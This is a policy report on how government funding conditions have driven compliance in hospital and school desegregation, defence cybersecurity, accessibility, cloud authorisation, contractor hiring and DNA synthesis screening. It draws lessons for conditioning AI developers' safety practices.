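Suppose the Black infant death rate held steady until 1966 and then fell by two per 1,000 a year in every county because families were earning more. A county with a hospital certified in 1967 would have eight fewer deaths per 1,000 in 1970 than in 1966. A straight line drawn through the earlier years would not predict that fall, so the method used in the Mississippi study could count it as an effect of certification. The later method subtracts the average change across all counties each year, so it would correctly show no effect from certification.

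Suppose instead that deaths fell everywhere because Black families gained access to better hospitals across the whole region at once. The later method would still subtract the common change and would wrongly show no effect. The Mississippi study may therefore overstate the effect of certification, and the five-state study may understate the effect of integration.

Almond and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that allowing for common yearly changes led to the same qualitative conclusions but made the estimates much less precise, because certification dates varied so little. Anderson and colleagues nearly reproduced the Mississippi results, but when they replaced the county trends with yearly effects, the apparent benefit became much smaller and lost statistical significance. When they included both, the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish between the two explanations, so the Mississippi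 data alone can't settle the question.

The comparison in the wider five-state sample depends heavily on only 68 of the 403 counties, because Black mothers in the other 335 already had access to a certified hospital in 1967. When the economists also counted a county as served if any neighbouring county had a certified hospital, they found a statistically significant increase in infant deaths. Access to a hospital is unlikely to have caused these deaths, so the result suggests that the comparison may reflect other differences between counties.

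Several other changes could explain the regional fall in deaths. Medicaid began in the five states at different times between 1966 and 1970, although most of Mississippi's improvement came before its programme started. Black southerners' incomes also rose, and births fell. *Fertility Decline in the Civil Rights Era* found that the fertility rate of southern Black women exceeded that of southern white women by 53 births in 1964 and by 33 in 1969, while the gap outside the South did not change. If births fell most among mothers whose babies faced the greatest risks, the death rate would have fallen even if hospitals had stayed the same.

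Later work has not clearly resolved the dispute. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the five-state paper for publication as *Imposing Policy on Reluctant Actors* (2025). Acceptance adds to the paper's standing, but the dates it relies on vary no more than before. A 2008 study by Amy Finkelstein and Robin McKnight, cited in the five-state paper, linked access to a certified hospital in the Mississippi Delta with 35% fewer pneumonia deaths among older non-white people. But integration may not explain all of the difference, because those patients had also gained insurance they could use there.

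The five-state study is more convincing on the narrow question of whether a county's certification date explains its infant deaths, because it covers more counties and removes changes that the Mississippi study could have mistaken for an effect of certification. The estimate of several thousand lives saved is therefore uncertain. But the study does not show that integration saved nobody, and it provides little evidence about whether Medicare money made hospitals desegregate. A hospital could have desegregated because of the money without measurably affecting infant deaths.

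### School grants and the 1966 guidelines

Schools provide a more direct test of the money's effect. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in Brown v. Board of Education that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later less than 1% of Black pupils in the average southern district attended school with any white pupils. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created large federal grants for districts with poor children. Because Title VI applied to the grants, a district had to desegregate to receive them.

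Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, studied what happened next in 916 districts across ten states of the former Confederacy. The average grant was $277 per pupil in 2007 dollars, about 17% of what districts had been spending per pupil in the early 1960s. The new grants were the largest part of the federal school money at risk.

HEW decided what counted as compliance for schools, as it did for hospitals. A district under a court desegregation order qualified automatically. Any other district had to submit a "voluntary" plan. The 1965 guidelines were vague and in practice required only a handful of Black pupils to move to white schools. The guidelines of March 1966 set targets that depended on how many had moved the year before:

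- A district that had moved 8 or 9% of its Black pupils was expected to double that share.
- One that had moved 4 or 5% was expected to triple it.
- One that had moved less than 4% was expected to make a proportionally larger increase.
- One that had moved nobody was expected to make a "substantial start".

Districts also had to begin mixing their teaching staff.

HEW acted on its threat, and by the autumn of 1966 it had deferred or ended funding for about 20% of the districts in the study. But it did not enforce its guidelines consistently. It lacked the figures on Black enrolment it needed to apply its own targets exactly, and the Justice Department wanted to pursue only the cases in which a district's plan was also badly designed or local intimidation had made it meaningless. In South Carolina, the one state with suitable records for both years, every district that met the guidelines got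 its money on time, while about 28% of those that seemed to fall short had their funds deferred. In the earlier model, q, the chance that the government detects and punishes a breach, was therefore near 0.28.

### Isolating the effect of grant size

Poorer districts got more money and also differed in other ways that affected segregation, so a simple comparison of districts with large and small grants would mislead. The economists avoided this problem by using the grant formula, which multiplied a district's number of poor children by half of its state's average spending per pupil. Two equally poor districts in different states could therefore have different amounts of money at risk.

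Suppose one state's formula pays $1,000 per poor child and another's pays $700. A district where half the children are poor gets $500 per pupil in the first state and $350 in the second. A district where a tenth are poor gets $100 in the first and $70 in the second. The funding gap between the two districts is therefore $400 per pupil in the first state and $280 in the second. If the money affected desegregation, poor districts in the first state should have desegregated more than their poverty alone would predict.

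This works only if nothing else about a state's spending changed how its poor and rich districts treated segregation. The economists cannot prove that, but they checked it in several ways. The size of a district's 1966 grant did not predict its desegregation in 1964, before the grants existed. The results changed little when the economists controlled for each district's Black share of enrolment, earlier spending and local support for Strom Thurmond, who ran for president as a segregationist in 1948. They also changed little when the economists excluded Alabama, where Governor George Wallace offered state money to districts that defied the guidelines.

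White families leaving a newly desegregated district could have distorted the figures too, because a fall in enrolment raises the grant per pupil. The economists therefore used enrolment from before the programme to predict each district's grant.

### Just enough to qualify

For every extra $100 in grant money per pupil that a district stood to lose, it was 8.4 percentage points less likely to have only token desegregation, which the study defines as less than 2% of Black pupils in schools with any white pupils. It was 12.9 points more likely to have between 2% and 6% in such schools. Above 6%, the size of the grant made no detectable difference.

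Districts with more money at risk therefore moved to about the level that the guidelines required of most of them, but no further. About 13% of districts went much further, with more than half of their Black pupils attending mixed schools in 1966. But these districts were mostly small and had few Black pupils, and extra grant money does not explain why they went further.

The result for teachers was similar but weaker. An extra $100 raised the chance that any Black teacher worked alongside white teachers by 6.7 percentage points, but this estimate falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

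Cascio and colleagues calculated that it would have taken a grant of about $1,200 per pupil to move the average district beyond token desegregation. That was more than 70% of the district's spending per pupil, which suggests that white school boards placed a very high value on segregation. The value may have been lower than $1,200, because if boards saw only a 28% chance of losing the grant, their expected loss was about $340 per pupil.

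### A worked example

The estimates can show how much the average grant of $277 changed.

1. Each $100 reduced the chance of token desegregation by 8.4 points, so $277 reduced it by about 23 points (2.77 × 8.4).
2. The share of districts with only token desegregation fell from 94.7% in 1964 to 30.5% in 1966, a drop of 64 points. The grants therefore account for about 36% of the drop (23 ÷ 64), which is also the study's own figure.
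3. A district that moved from the middle of the token range to the middle of the next one went from 1% of Black pupils in mixed schools to 4%, a gain of 3 points.
4. If 23% of districts each gained 3 points, the average across all districts rose by about 0.7 points. The actual rise was from 0.8% to 18.1%, or about 17 points, so the grants account for only 4% of it.

In an average-sized district of about 6,100 pupils, 37% of them Black, the change in step 3 would put roughly 70 more Black children in mixed schools, while more than 2,100 would still attend all-Black schools. The district would keep a grant of about $1.7 million.

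The estimate is 8.4 points, but the data are compatible with values from about zero to 17. The example also assumes that every dollar at risk had the same effect. But the contrast between 36% and 4% depends mostly on how little the guidelines called for, and a somewhat larger or smaller estimate would not remove it.

### Meeting a criterion and achieving its purpose

The school condition was meant to end separate school systems for Black and white children. In 1966 HEW measured progress by the share of Black pupils who had transferred, and districts responded to that measure. Likewise, a hospital could assign its rooms as the inspectors required and still treat few Black patients.

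An AI developer could also meet a criterion without serving its purpose. Suppose a contract requires a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and the agency checks only that a report exists. The developer could ask the model a few obvious questions, record its refusals and collect the money, even though a determined attacker might still get the information. A condition that specified how hard the testers must try would cost more to meet and to check.

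Meeting a low threshold still has some value. A school board that had refused to put any Black child in a white school gave up that principle when it admitted a few. HEW also raised its requirements, and by 1968 it wanted districts to have no identifiably Black or white schools. The study can't measure how districts responded to the tougher rules, because Congress changed the grant formula in 1967 and removed the differences between states on which the method depends.

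### Grants compared with court orders

Court orders were no stricter than the guidelines at first. In 1966 the median district under a court order had 2.5% of its Black pupils in mixed schools, compared with 5.6% for other districts. Because a court order counted as compliance, some districts sought one to avoid HEW's demands. In December 1966 a federal appeals court complained that many of them "had not moved an inch toward desegregation".

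The courts then became much more demanding. In 1968 the Supreme Court required districts to dismantle their dual systems, drawing on HEW's guidelines of that year, and in 1971 it approved busing pupils to achieve racial balance. Cascio and colleagues measured segregation by the share of pupils who would have had to change schools for every school to match its district's racial mix. The average fell from 0.69 in 1968 to 0.25 in 1970 and 0.20 in 1976. The threat of losing money disappeared after the Nixon administration stopped cutting off funds in 1969, but the threat of a court order grew, and the share of districts under one rose from 30% in 1968 to 55% in 1976.

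Districts with larger grants in 1966 were no less segregated than others in these later years. But they were about 10 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1970 for every extra $100 per pupil they had been offered. The early money seems to have helped some districts desegregate as much as others without a court order. This effect had faded by 1972.

Grant conditions and court orders also reinforced each other. The guidelines gave judges a common standard and political cover for stricter orders, and the prospect of a lawsuit made it less attractive for a district to give up its grant and stay segregated. The changes after 1968 therefore cannot be credited to the courts alone, and the 1966 condition might have achieved less without them.

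### The effect of a condition that everyone faces

Every district faced the condition, so the school study measures only the effect of having more money at risk than another district. Suppose that half of all school boards had desegregated once any money was at risk, because the risk gave them an excuse that angry white parents would accept, and that larger sums had changed nothing. A comparison of large and small grants would have found no effect.

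By the study's method, the grants account for about 36% of the move away from token desegregation. Some of the other 64% may also have come from the funding condition, through published targets, the example of neighbouring districts or school boards' relief at having someone else to blame. Some surely came from the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the growing threat of lawsuits. The study can't show how much of the 64% came from the condition and how much from these other causes.

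The problem is worse for hospitals, since most faced the same condition and deadline, and the inspection campaign ran at the same time. A better design would compare recipients under a condition with similar organisations outside it. Studies of hiring by federal contractors, which the next section covers, come closer to this because many firms have no federal contracts. Southern hospitals in 1966 had almost no comparison group, because nearly every hospital wanted Medicare's money.

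## Compliance by federal contractors with earlier security, accessibility and hiring rules

Companies that sell to the federal government have worked under funding conditions for decades. Their record is a better guide to how AI developers might comply than the record of hospitals or school boards, because most contractors, like AI developers, are private firms with other customers. The government has checked their compliance by methods ranging from accepting suppliers' own statements to sending inspectors.

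### The 110 security requirements for defence suppliers

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Many keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. Since 2016, a contract clause has required them to protect this information by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, a firm must require a second proof of identity at login, scan its systems for vulnerabilities and test how it would respond to an attack.

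Suppliers score their own compliance with 110 requirements. Each supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on the requirement's importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. A supplier that missed ten requirements of each weight would meet 80 requirements but score only 20 points.

For years, a bad security score did little harm to a supplier. At first, a firm only had to sign the contract. A rule that took effect in November 2020 required bidders to post a score but set no minimum, so a firm with a negative score could still win a contract.

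### What auditors found

For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen had an expired contract, held no sensitive information or kept it only on government systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them. These included weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication.

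The auditors did not choose the firms at random, so the result cannot be used to estimate the failure rate among suppliers in general. But if half of all suppliers had complied fully, the chance that nine firms picked at random would all fall short would have been only about 1 in 500.

The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a supplier's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which suppliers held sensitive information. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) noted that some of the inspector general's recommendations had been open for more than 1,500 days. The 2020 rule on posting scores did not cover existing contracts, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) warned that security problems at contractors holding those contracts could therefore remain undetected.

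Later checks gave similar results. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a CSET report on what cybersecurity purchasing can teach AI policy, cites a 2022 Pentagon report that found hundreds of unmet requirements among 117 suppliers. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers the same year, 70% claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 13% met the minimum. Government assessors Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, reported that suppliers most often failed the requirements for approved encryption and a second check at login. The 2019 audit had also found failures to meet the login requirement.

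Some suppliers lied about their security, but many others seem to have found the requirements difficult or misunderstood them. The Pentagon's own systems met only 78% of the same requirements, according to a GAO finding reported in PubKGroup's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*. A private assessor's figures in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cover suppliers that knew about the clause and wanted to comply. On average, they had fully implemented 39% of the requirements, and the large companies among them nearly 60%.

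### The move to outside certification

After the 2019 audit, the Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check suppliers' compliance in the most important cases. The first version would have required outside audits of about 221,000 suppliers. Companies objected to the cost, and Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, objected that private assessors would in effect decide who could bid for a contract, which he considered the government's job. The Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit to about 78,000.

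The revised programme has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. The supplier checks itself against 15 requirements every year.
- **Level 2** covers more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. An accredited private firm assesses the supplier every three years if the information relates to defence. Other suppliers assess themselves.
- **Level 3** adds 24 requirements meant to stop highly capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. Government staff do the assessment.

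The Department of Defense published the main rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, in October 2024. A second rule put CMMC into contracts from 10 November 2025 and began a three-year rollout. The first phase required only self-assessments. Outside certification was due to start on 10 November 2026, more than seven years after the audit that had shown the need for it.

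GAO reported the department's estimate that the programme would cost $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year. Schoemaker puts the average yearly cost at about $14,300 for a supplier that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that needs certification, excluding the security measures themselves. A firm with $300,000 a year in Pentagon sales and a 10% profit margin would earn $30,000, less than the cost of certification, so it would do better to leave the defence market. For a firm with $30 million in sales, certification would cost about 0.1% of sales.

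### Why the Pentagon suspended certification

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Department of War suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that compliance costs were driving small businesses away and that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the cost for small businesses at over $7 billion.

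GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms in December 2025. If 78,000 suppliers each needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to do about 280 a year. These figures suggest a severe shortage of assessors, but ISI, which sells compliance services, reported in *CMMC Bottleneck* that suppliers had used less than 10% of the available capacity, largely because they were not ready. Both may be true, since suppliers that delay assessments could leave assessors idle for months and then overwhelm them just before the deadline.

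The government was not ready either. Programme managers wanted 70% of the relevant purchasing staff to take new training courses within a year of the programme's start, which meant about 113,000 people for the introductory course. By September 2025, 267 had finished it. GAO also warned in March 2026 that small firms might leave and that there might be too few assessors. Officials had planned to deal with such problems by waiving the assessments, but GAO thought frequent waivers could undermine the programme.

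Suppliers still have to meet the 110 requirements, and the self-assessment is now stricter than it was before CMMC. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* explains that a Level 2 supplier needs at least 88 points to submit its score, and any requirements it has not yet met must be worth one point each. It has 180 days to meet them. But during the suspension, officials may not require outside certification in new solicitations.

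*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Defense Department's request for comments supported the pause. Davies told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment shows a supplier's defences only on the day it takes place. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026) against loosening the standard. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

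Suppliers' scores improved as certification approached. In surveys by CyberSheath, a consulting firm, the average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the share of suppliers who were highly confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. The prospect of an outside check may have led firms both to fix problems and to look harder for them.

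This evidence is weak, since CyberSheath sells compliance services and the suppliers scored themselves. Another 2026 survey, reported by MeriTalk, found that 96% of respondents were confident their score would hold up in a review, although only 60% had a current score on file. Even the improved average of 51 is well below the 88 that a supplier now needs. Among companies that went through an outside review, 37% did not pass the first time, though they had presumably thought they were ready.

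### False Claims Act settlements

The Justice Department can sue a supplier that lies about its security under the False Claims Act. Three settlements show the range of cases:

- **Aerojet Rocketdyne**, a rocket engine maker, agreed in 2022 to pay $9 million. Its former head of cybersecurity had accused it of misrepresenting its compliance to win contracts.
- **MORSECORP**, a small Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104. A consultant later told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the record for almost a year, by which time the government had served it with a subpoena.
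- **Raytheon and Nightwing**, which had bought one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million over an internal system that Raytheon had used for work on 29 defence contracts.

Ancitus, a compliance vendor, counted nine cybersecurity settlements worth $52 million in fiscal 2025, five of them in cases started by whistleblowers. Even if all nine had involved defence suppliers, that would be about one settlement for every 9,000 suppliers that handle the more sensitive information. A supplier with a false score was therefore unlikely to pay a settlement over it in any one year.

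Such penalties also matter much less to large companies. Raytheon's parent, RTX, had sales of about $80 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million was less than an hour's revenue. MORSECORP's settlement was probably a far greater financial burden.

Whistleblowers can receive 15 to 30% of what the government recovers, which gives employees a reason to report a false certification. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, though a senior engineer's shares in a successful AI company could be worth more.

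### Accessible technology under Section 508

Section 508 requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology. Congress made it enforceable in 1998, and it began to apply to purchases in 2001. Agencies now apply an international standard for accessible web content, which requires, for example, that screen-reading software can describe an image or a button to a blind person.

Section 508 places the legal duty on the agency, not on the company that sells to it. A vendor usually fills in a template describing how far its product conforms to the accessibility standards, and officials compare the answers. If no product on the market conforms fully, the agency must buy the one that comes closest while still meeting its needs. Conformance therefore often helps decide which vendor wins, and a vendor that improves its product can beat a competitor even if both fall short of the standards.

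Accessibility features spread to commercial products partly because selling one version of a product costs a vendor less than selling two. State governments and universities also began asking vendors for the same accessibility template, so the rule affected far more sales than federal purchases alone.

Federal accessibility rules may have helped persuade Apple to build a screen reader into the Mac. After another company stopped selling the main screen reader for Macs in 2003, blind people had no good way to use new ones, and agencies and schools with accessibility duties had a reason to buy other computers. Apple included its own screen reader in every Mac from 2005. But disability lawsuits and Apple's other customers also put pressure on the company, and nobody has measured how much of the change came from federal purchasing.

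Full conformance with the accessibility standard is much rarer than accessible features. In its first government-wide assessment, for fiscal 2023, GSA scored agencies' conformance at about 1.8 out of 5. Fewer than 30% of the most-viewed web pages, documents and other items fully met the standard. Agencies made many of these items themselves, so vendors are responsible for only part of the failure.

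Oversight was also limited. The Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years, but it published no report between 2012 and 2023. A vendor that overstated its product's accessibility in its template risked little beyond a customer complaint.

### Cloud authorisation under FedRAMP

FedRAMP began as OMB guidance and became a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Before agencies use a service, an accredited private assessor examines it and reports to both the company and the government. A government official then decides whether to authorise it.

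FedRAMP took years to become a real requirement. OMB launched it in 2011, but Congress's auditors found in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies were still using some cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. Agencies' use of authorised services was growing quickly, though, with authorisations rising from 390 to 926 in two years. Congress wrote the scheme into law in 2022.

Schoemaker thinks outside auditing worked better in FedRAMP than in CMMC because FedRAMP needed far fewer audits and the government kept the final decision. Each FedRAMP audit also covers a single product instead of a whole company's computer systems. This is encouraging for AI, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and the government could inspect all of them with a small fraction of the staff CMMC would have needed.

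### Hiring by federal contractors

The best evidence on how a condition changes firms comes from Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin, and an amendment in 1967 added sex. Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more generally also had to write an affirmative action plan, with goals for hiring from groups underrepresented in their workforce. The order applied to all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no government work.

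Enforcement was light. The Labor Department reviewed only about 2% of contractor workplaces a year, according to a 2016 report by Congress's auditors. About 85% of the workplaces it selected in 2015 missed the 30-day deadline for sending in their plan. The department could debar a contractor but very rarely did. It more often negotiated an agreement, which sometimes included back pay for people the firm had turned away.

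Economists could study the order's effects because large employers report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year, whether or not they have federal contracts. Employers without contracts serve as a comparison group, which the studies of southern hospitals lacked.

Conrad Miller's 2017 paper, *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used these reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their companies gained or lost contractor status and compare them with workplaces whose status did not change at the same time. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees was on average 0.8 percentage points higher than it otherwise would have been, which is four more Black employees in a workplace of 500.

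The Black share continued to grow even after a company stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes this partly to better screening. Suppose a firm has always hired through its employees' friends, most of whom are white. To meet its goals, it pays to set up a personnel office and test applicants' skills. It can now recognise good Black applicants it used to overlook, and it has no reason to close the office when the contract ends.

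Other explanations are possible. A former contractor may keep its plan going because it hopes to win another contract. New Black employees may also recommend people they know, which would keep the share rising without any new policy.

In a 2016 study of more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003, Fidan Ana Kurtulus also found that the gains lasted after a firm stopped being a contractor. Much of the gain came within four years of the firm's becoming one. Black and Native American workers benefited most. Contractors' gains over other firms grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s and slowed sharply after that.

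Jonathan Leonard's studies suggest that enforcement mattered. He found that Black employment grew faster at contractors than at other firms between 1974 and 1980, but that this advantage disappeared in the early 1980s, after the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement. He also found that contractors with higher hiring goals later hired more, but still fell far short of those goals.

These studies can't show how much the order raised Black employment across the economy. If a contractor hired a Black engineer away from a firm without contracts, the Black share of the contractor's workforce rose and the other firm's fell. Firms that win contracts may also be growing for other reasons, so they have more vacancies to fill and their workforce can change faster.

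President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025. The revocation could in principle test whether the gains in minority hiring last when every contractor is released at once. But contractors now also face the 2026 clause against "racially discriminatory" DEI activities, which pushes many of them to drop programmes they began under the order. If minority hiring falls, it will be hard to tell whether the gains were fragile or the new clause reversed them.

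### How closely these rules resemble AI safety practices

| Condition | Who checks | Main sanction | Reach | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence cybersecurity | Mostly the supplier; outside certification suspended | Loss of eligibility; False Claims Act | Systems that hold government information | Deficiencies at all nine firms audited in 2019; self-assessed scores rose before certification was due |
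| Section 508 | The agency, often from the vendor's own statement | A lost sale | The product sold, usually the same as the commercial one | Accessible features spread, but under 30% of the most-viewed items fully conformed in 2023 |
| FedRAMP | A private assessor, then the government | No authorisation to sell | The cloud service sold | Authorisations rose from 390 to 926 in two years; 15 of 24 agencies still used some unauthorised services |
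| Executive Order 11246 | Labor Department reviews of about 2% of workplaces a year | Negotiated agreements; very rarely debarment | The whole firm | Black share of employees up 0.8 points after five years, with gains that outlasted the contract |

Protecting model weights is the safety practice closest to an existing rule. The same kinds of defences protect model weights and missile drawings, and an assessor can check whether a developer has them. However, the existing clause covers information that belongs to the government or that a company creates for it, so a developer's own weights generally fall outside it. It also does not apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. BDO suggests that suppliers may be able to keep their commercial operations out of scope by building a separate secure system for government data. A developer that did this could leave its weights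 on a less secure network. A condition meant to protect the weights would have to name them and would probably need requirements closer to Level 3, because the likely thieves include foreign governments.

Pentagon suppliers must already report cyberattacks that affect sensitive information. Schoemaker recommends the same approach for AI but points out that AI incidents are harder to define. A stolen password is clearly an incident, but a model that gives a customer harmful advice may be working exactly as its developer built it. The contract would therefore have to specify which outcomes count as incidents.

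Testing for dangerous capabilities resembles FedRAMP in form, because an assessor could examine one model and leave the decision to an official. But a FedRAMP assessor checks the service against a written list of security controls, and no equivalent list exists to establish whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. If the government wrote one, it would have to keep it current. NIST issued a new version of the 110 requirements in May 2024, but the Pentagon was still using the old one in July 2026. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

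Schoemaker advises sorting AI systems by risk and paying for audits only where the risk is high. He criticises OMB's 2024 guidance because it would apply the same minimum practices to an AI-controlled sorting arm on an assembly line and a missile guidance system. Sorting by risk would have spared many small defence suppliers the cost of an audit. General-purpose models are harder to sort this way because the same model can summarise emails for one customer and help another find weaknesses in a power company's software.

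Executive Order 11246 offers a model for setting safety conditions before there is a settled standard. Each contractor wrote its own plan instead of meeting a common target, and the government could examine whether the firm had made a real effort to follow it. An agency could similarly require a developer to write its own safety plan, with specific tests and dates, and then check whether it had kept to the plan. Leonard found that firms fell far short of their hiring goals, and developers may also fall short of their plans. He could measure the firms' shortfall because employers had to report their workforce in the same categories every year. Developers would have to report their tests in a similarly consistent form for anyone to measure theirs.

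## Conditions on research grants, subsidies and federal land

A university that takes a research grant or a company that builds on federal land is getting government help with its own work, whereas the contractors in the previous section were selling something to the government. Biologists have accepted conditions on such help for half a century.

### The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some scientists feared that this work might accidentally produce a dangerous microbe. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for it.

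The NIH Guidelines bind institutions as a condition of federal funding, not as a regulation. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution with any federal funding for recombinant DNA research must apply the Guidelines to all its research of that kind, even projects with no federal money. A university with one federally funded recombinant DNA project and fifty privately funded ones would have to apply them to all fifty-one. The condition is therefore firm-wide, though it covers only one type of research.

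The institution does most of the checking itself, through a biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, and at least two must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. It reviews whether the procedures, staff and facilities for an experiment are adequate. The amount of review depends on the risk, as the categories in the current edition of the Guidelines, from NIH (2024), show:

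- Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin needs approval from both NIH and the committee before work starts.
- Experiments with many disease-causing organisms, or with more than 10 litres of culture, need the committee's approval first.
- Some lower-risk experiments can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee.
- Other experiments are exempt.

If an institution breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research there.

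Universities have a strong financial reason to comply even if NIH rarely punishes anyone. Suppose a university would be $50 million a year worse off without its grants for this research, and its committee costs $1 million a year to run. By the earlier formula, complying pays if the chance of being caught and punished is above 2%.

Evidence on how well institutions comply is mostly indirect. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a survey about a related policy on "dual-use" research, which is legitimate work that could be misused to cause harm. Public and non-profit institutions were more likely than for-profit ones to review experiments that the policy did not cover. Respondents at institutions with larger biosafety teams also reported more effective compliance. But respondents were describing their own workplaces, and a committee that reviews every form it receives may still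 miss experiments that nobody submitted.

NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* now requires institutions to post the minutes of committee meetings held since 1 June 2025 on a public website, with some redactions. The public can therefore find out whether the committee met and what it discussed, but not whether the laboratory followed the committee's instructions.

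A private company that takes no federal money for this work does not have to follow the Guidelines unless a local rule requires it. NIH invites such companies to comply voluntarily and has procedures to protect the trade secrets of those that do. Some companies do comply, and *Pathogen Security* notes that use of the Guidelines has spread beyond institutions with government funds. A company may comply to reassure investors or because its scientists learned the rules at university. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* points out that without legislation the government can only invite privately funded laboratories to take part in oversight of dual-use research.

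The Guidelines may have helped keep this gap open. After 1976, members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but none passed, partly because the Guidelines seemed to be working. If a condition on AI grants worked as well at universities, Congress might see less need for a law that covered the companies.

### Using buyers to change DNA suppliers

A laboratory can order DNA over the internet by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. In 2002 scientists built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, without starting from a live virus, and in 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London. A supplier can reduce the danger by screening, which means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

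Many suppliers were screening voluntarily by the late 2000s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* attributes this to worries about biosecurity, reputation and future regulation. But screening costs money, especially when an expert has to examine a suspicious match, and the price of synthetic DNA was falling. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper method with no human analysis. Critics objected that it was less effective, and the manufacturers withdrew it within months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

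In December 2006, a federal advisory board suggested tying federal research funding to the use of suppliers that comply with common standards. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived the idea because AI might help people without much training design or build a pathogen. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the resulting rules in April 2024 as the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

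From 26 April 2025, the framework required researchers spending federal life sciences money on synthetic DNA, or on the benchtop machines that make it, to buy only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. Suppliers had no enforceable duty to comply, but *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that those that refused would lose access to a significant part of the American market.

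That part is probably very large. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Suppose they also account for three-quarters of a supplier's sales and buy only with federal money. On the assumptions used earlier for hospitals and AI companies, the supplier would give up all its private customers before it gave up the funded ones. It would accept losing 60% of its private sales even if the chance of punishment were only 20%. The frontier developer in the earlier example could justify losing less than 1%.

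But an average can hide the suppliers that matter most. A firm that sells only to private buyers loses nothing by refusing to screen, and it may attract customers who want cheaper DNA or fewer questions.

### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying rule took effect, President Trump ordered its revision. His order gave the science office until August to revise or replace the framework, but the new version came 15 months late. It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats the old framework as in force until it was replaced, while Epstein and colleagues write that the order cancelled the funding requirements. Suppliers therefore had little reason to pay for better screening systems quickly.

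The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a much stronger condition. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

1. screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified;
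2. verify its customers;
3. report flagged orders; and
4. keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas the old framework relied on a patchwork of self-attestation. Except during limited offline use, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.

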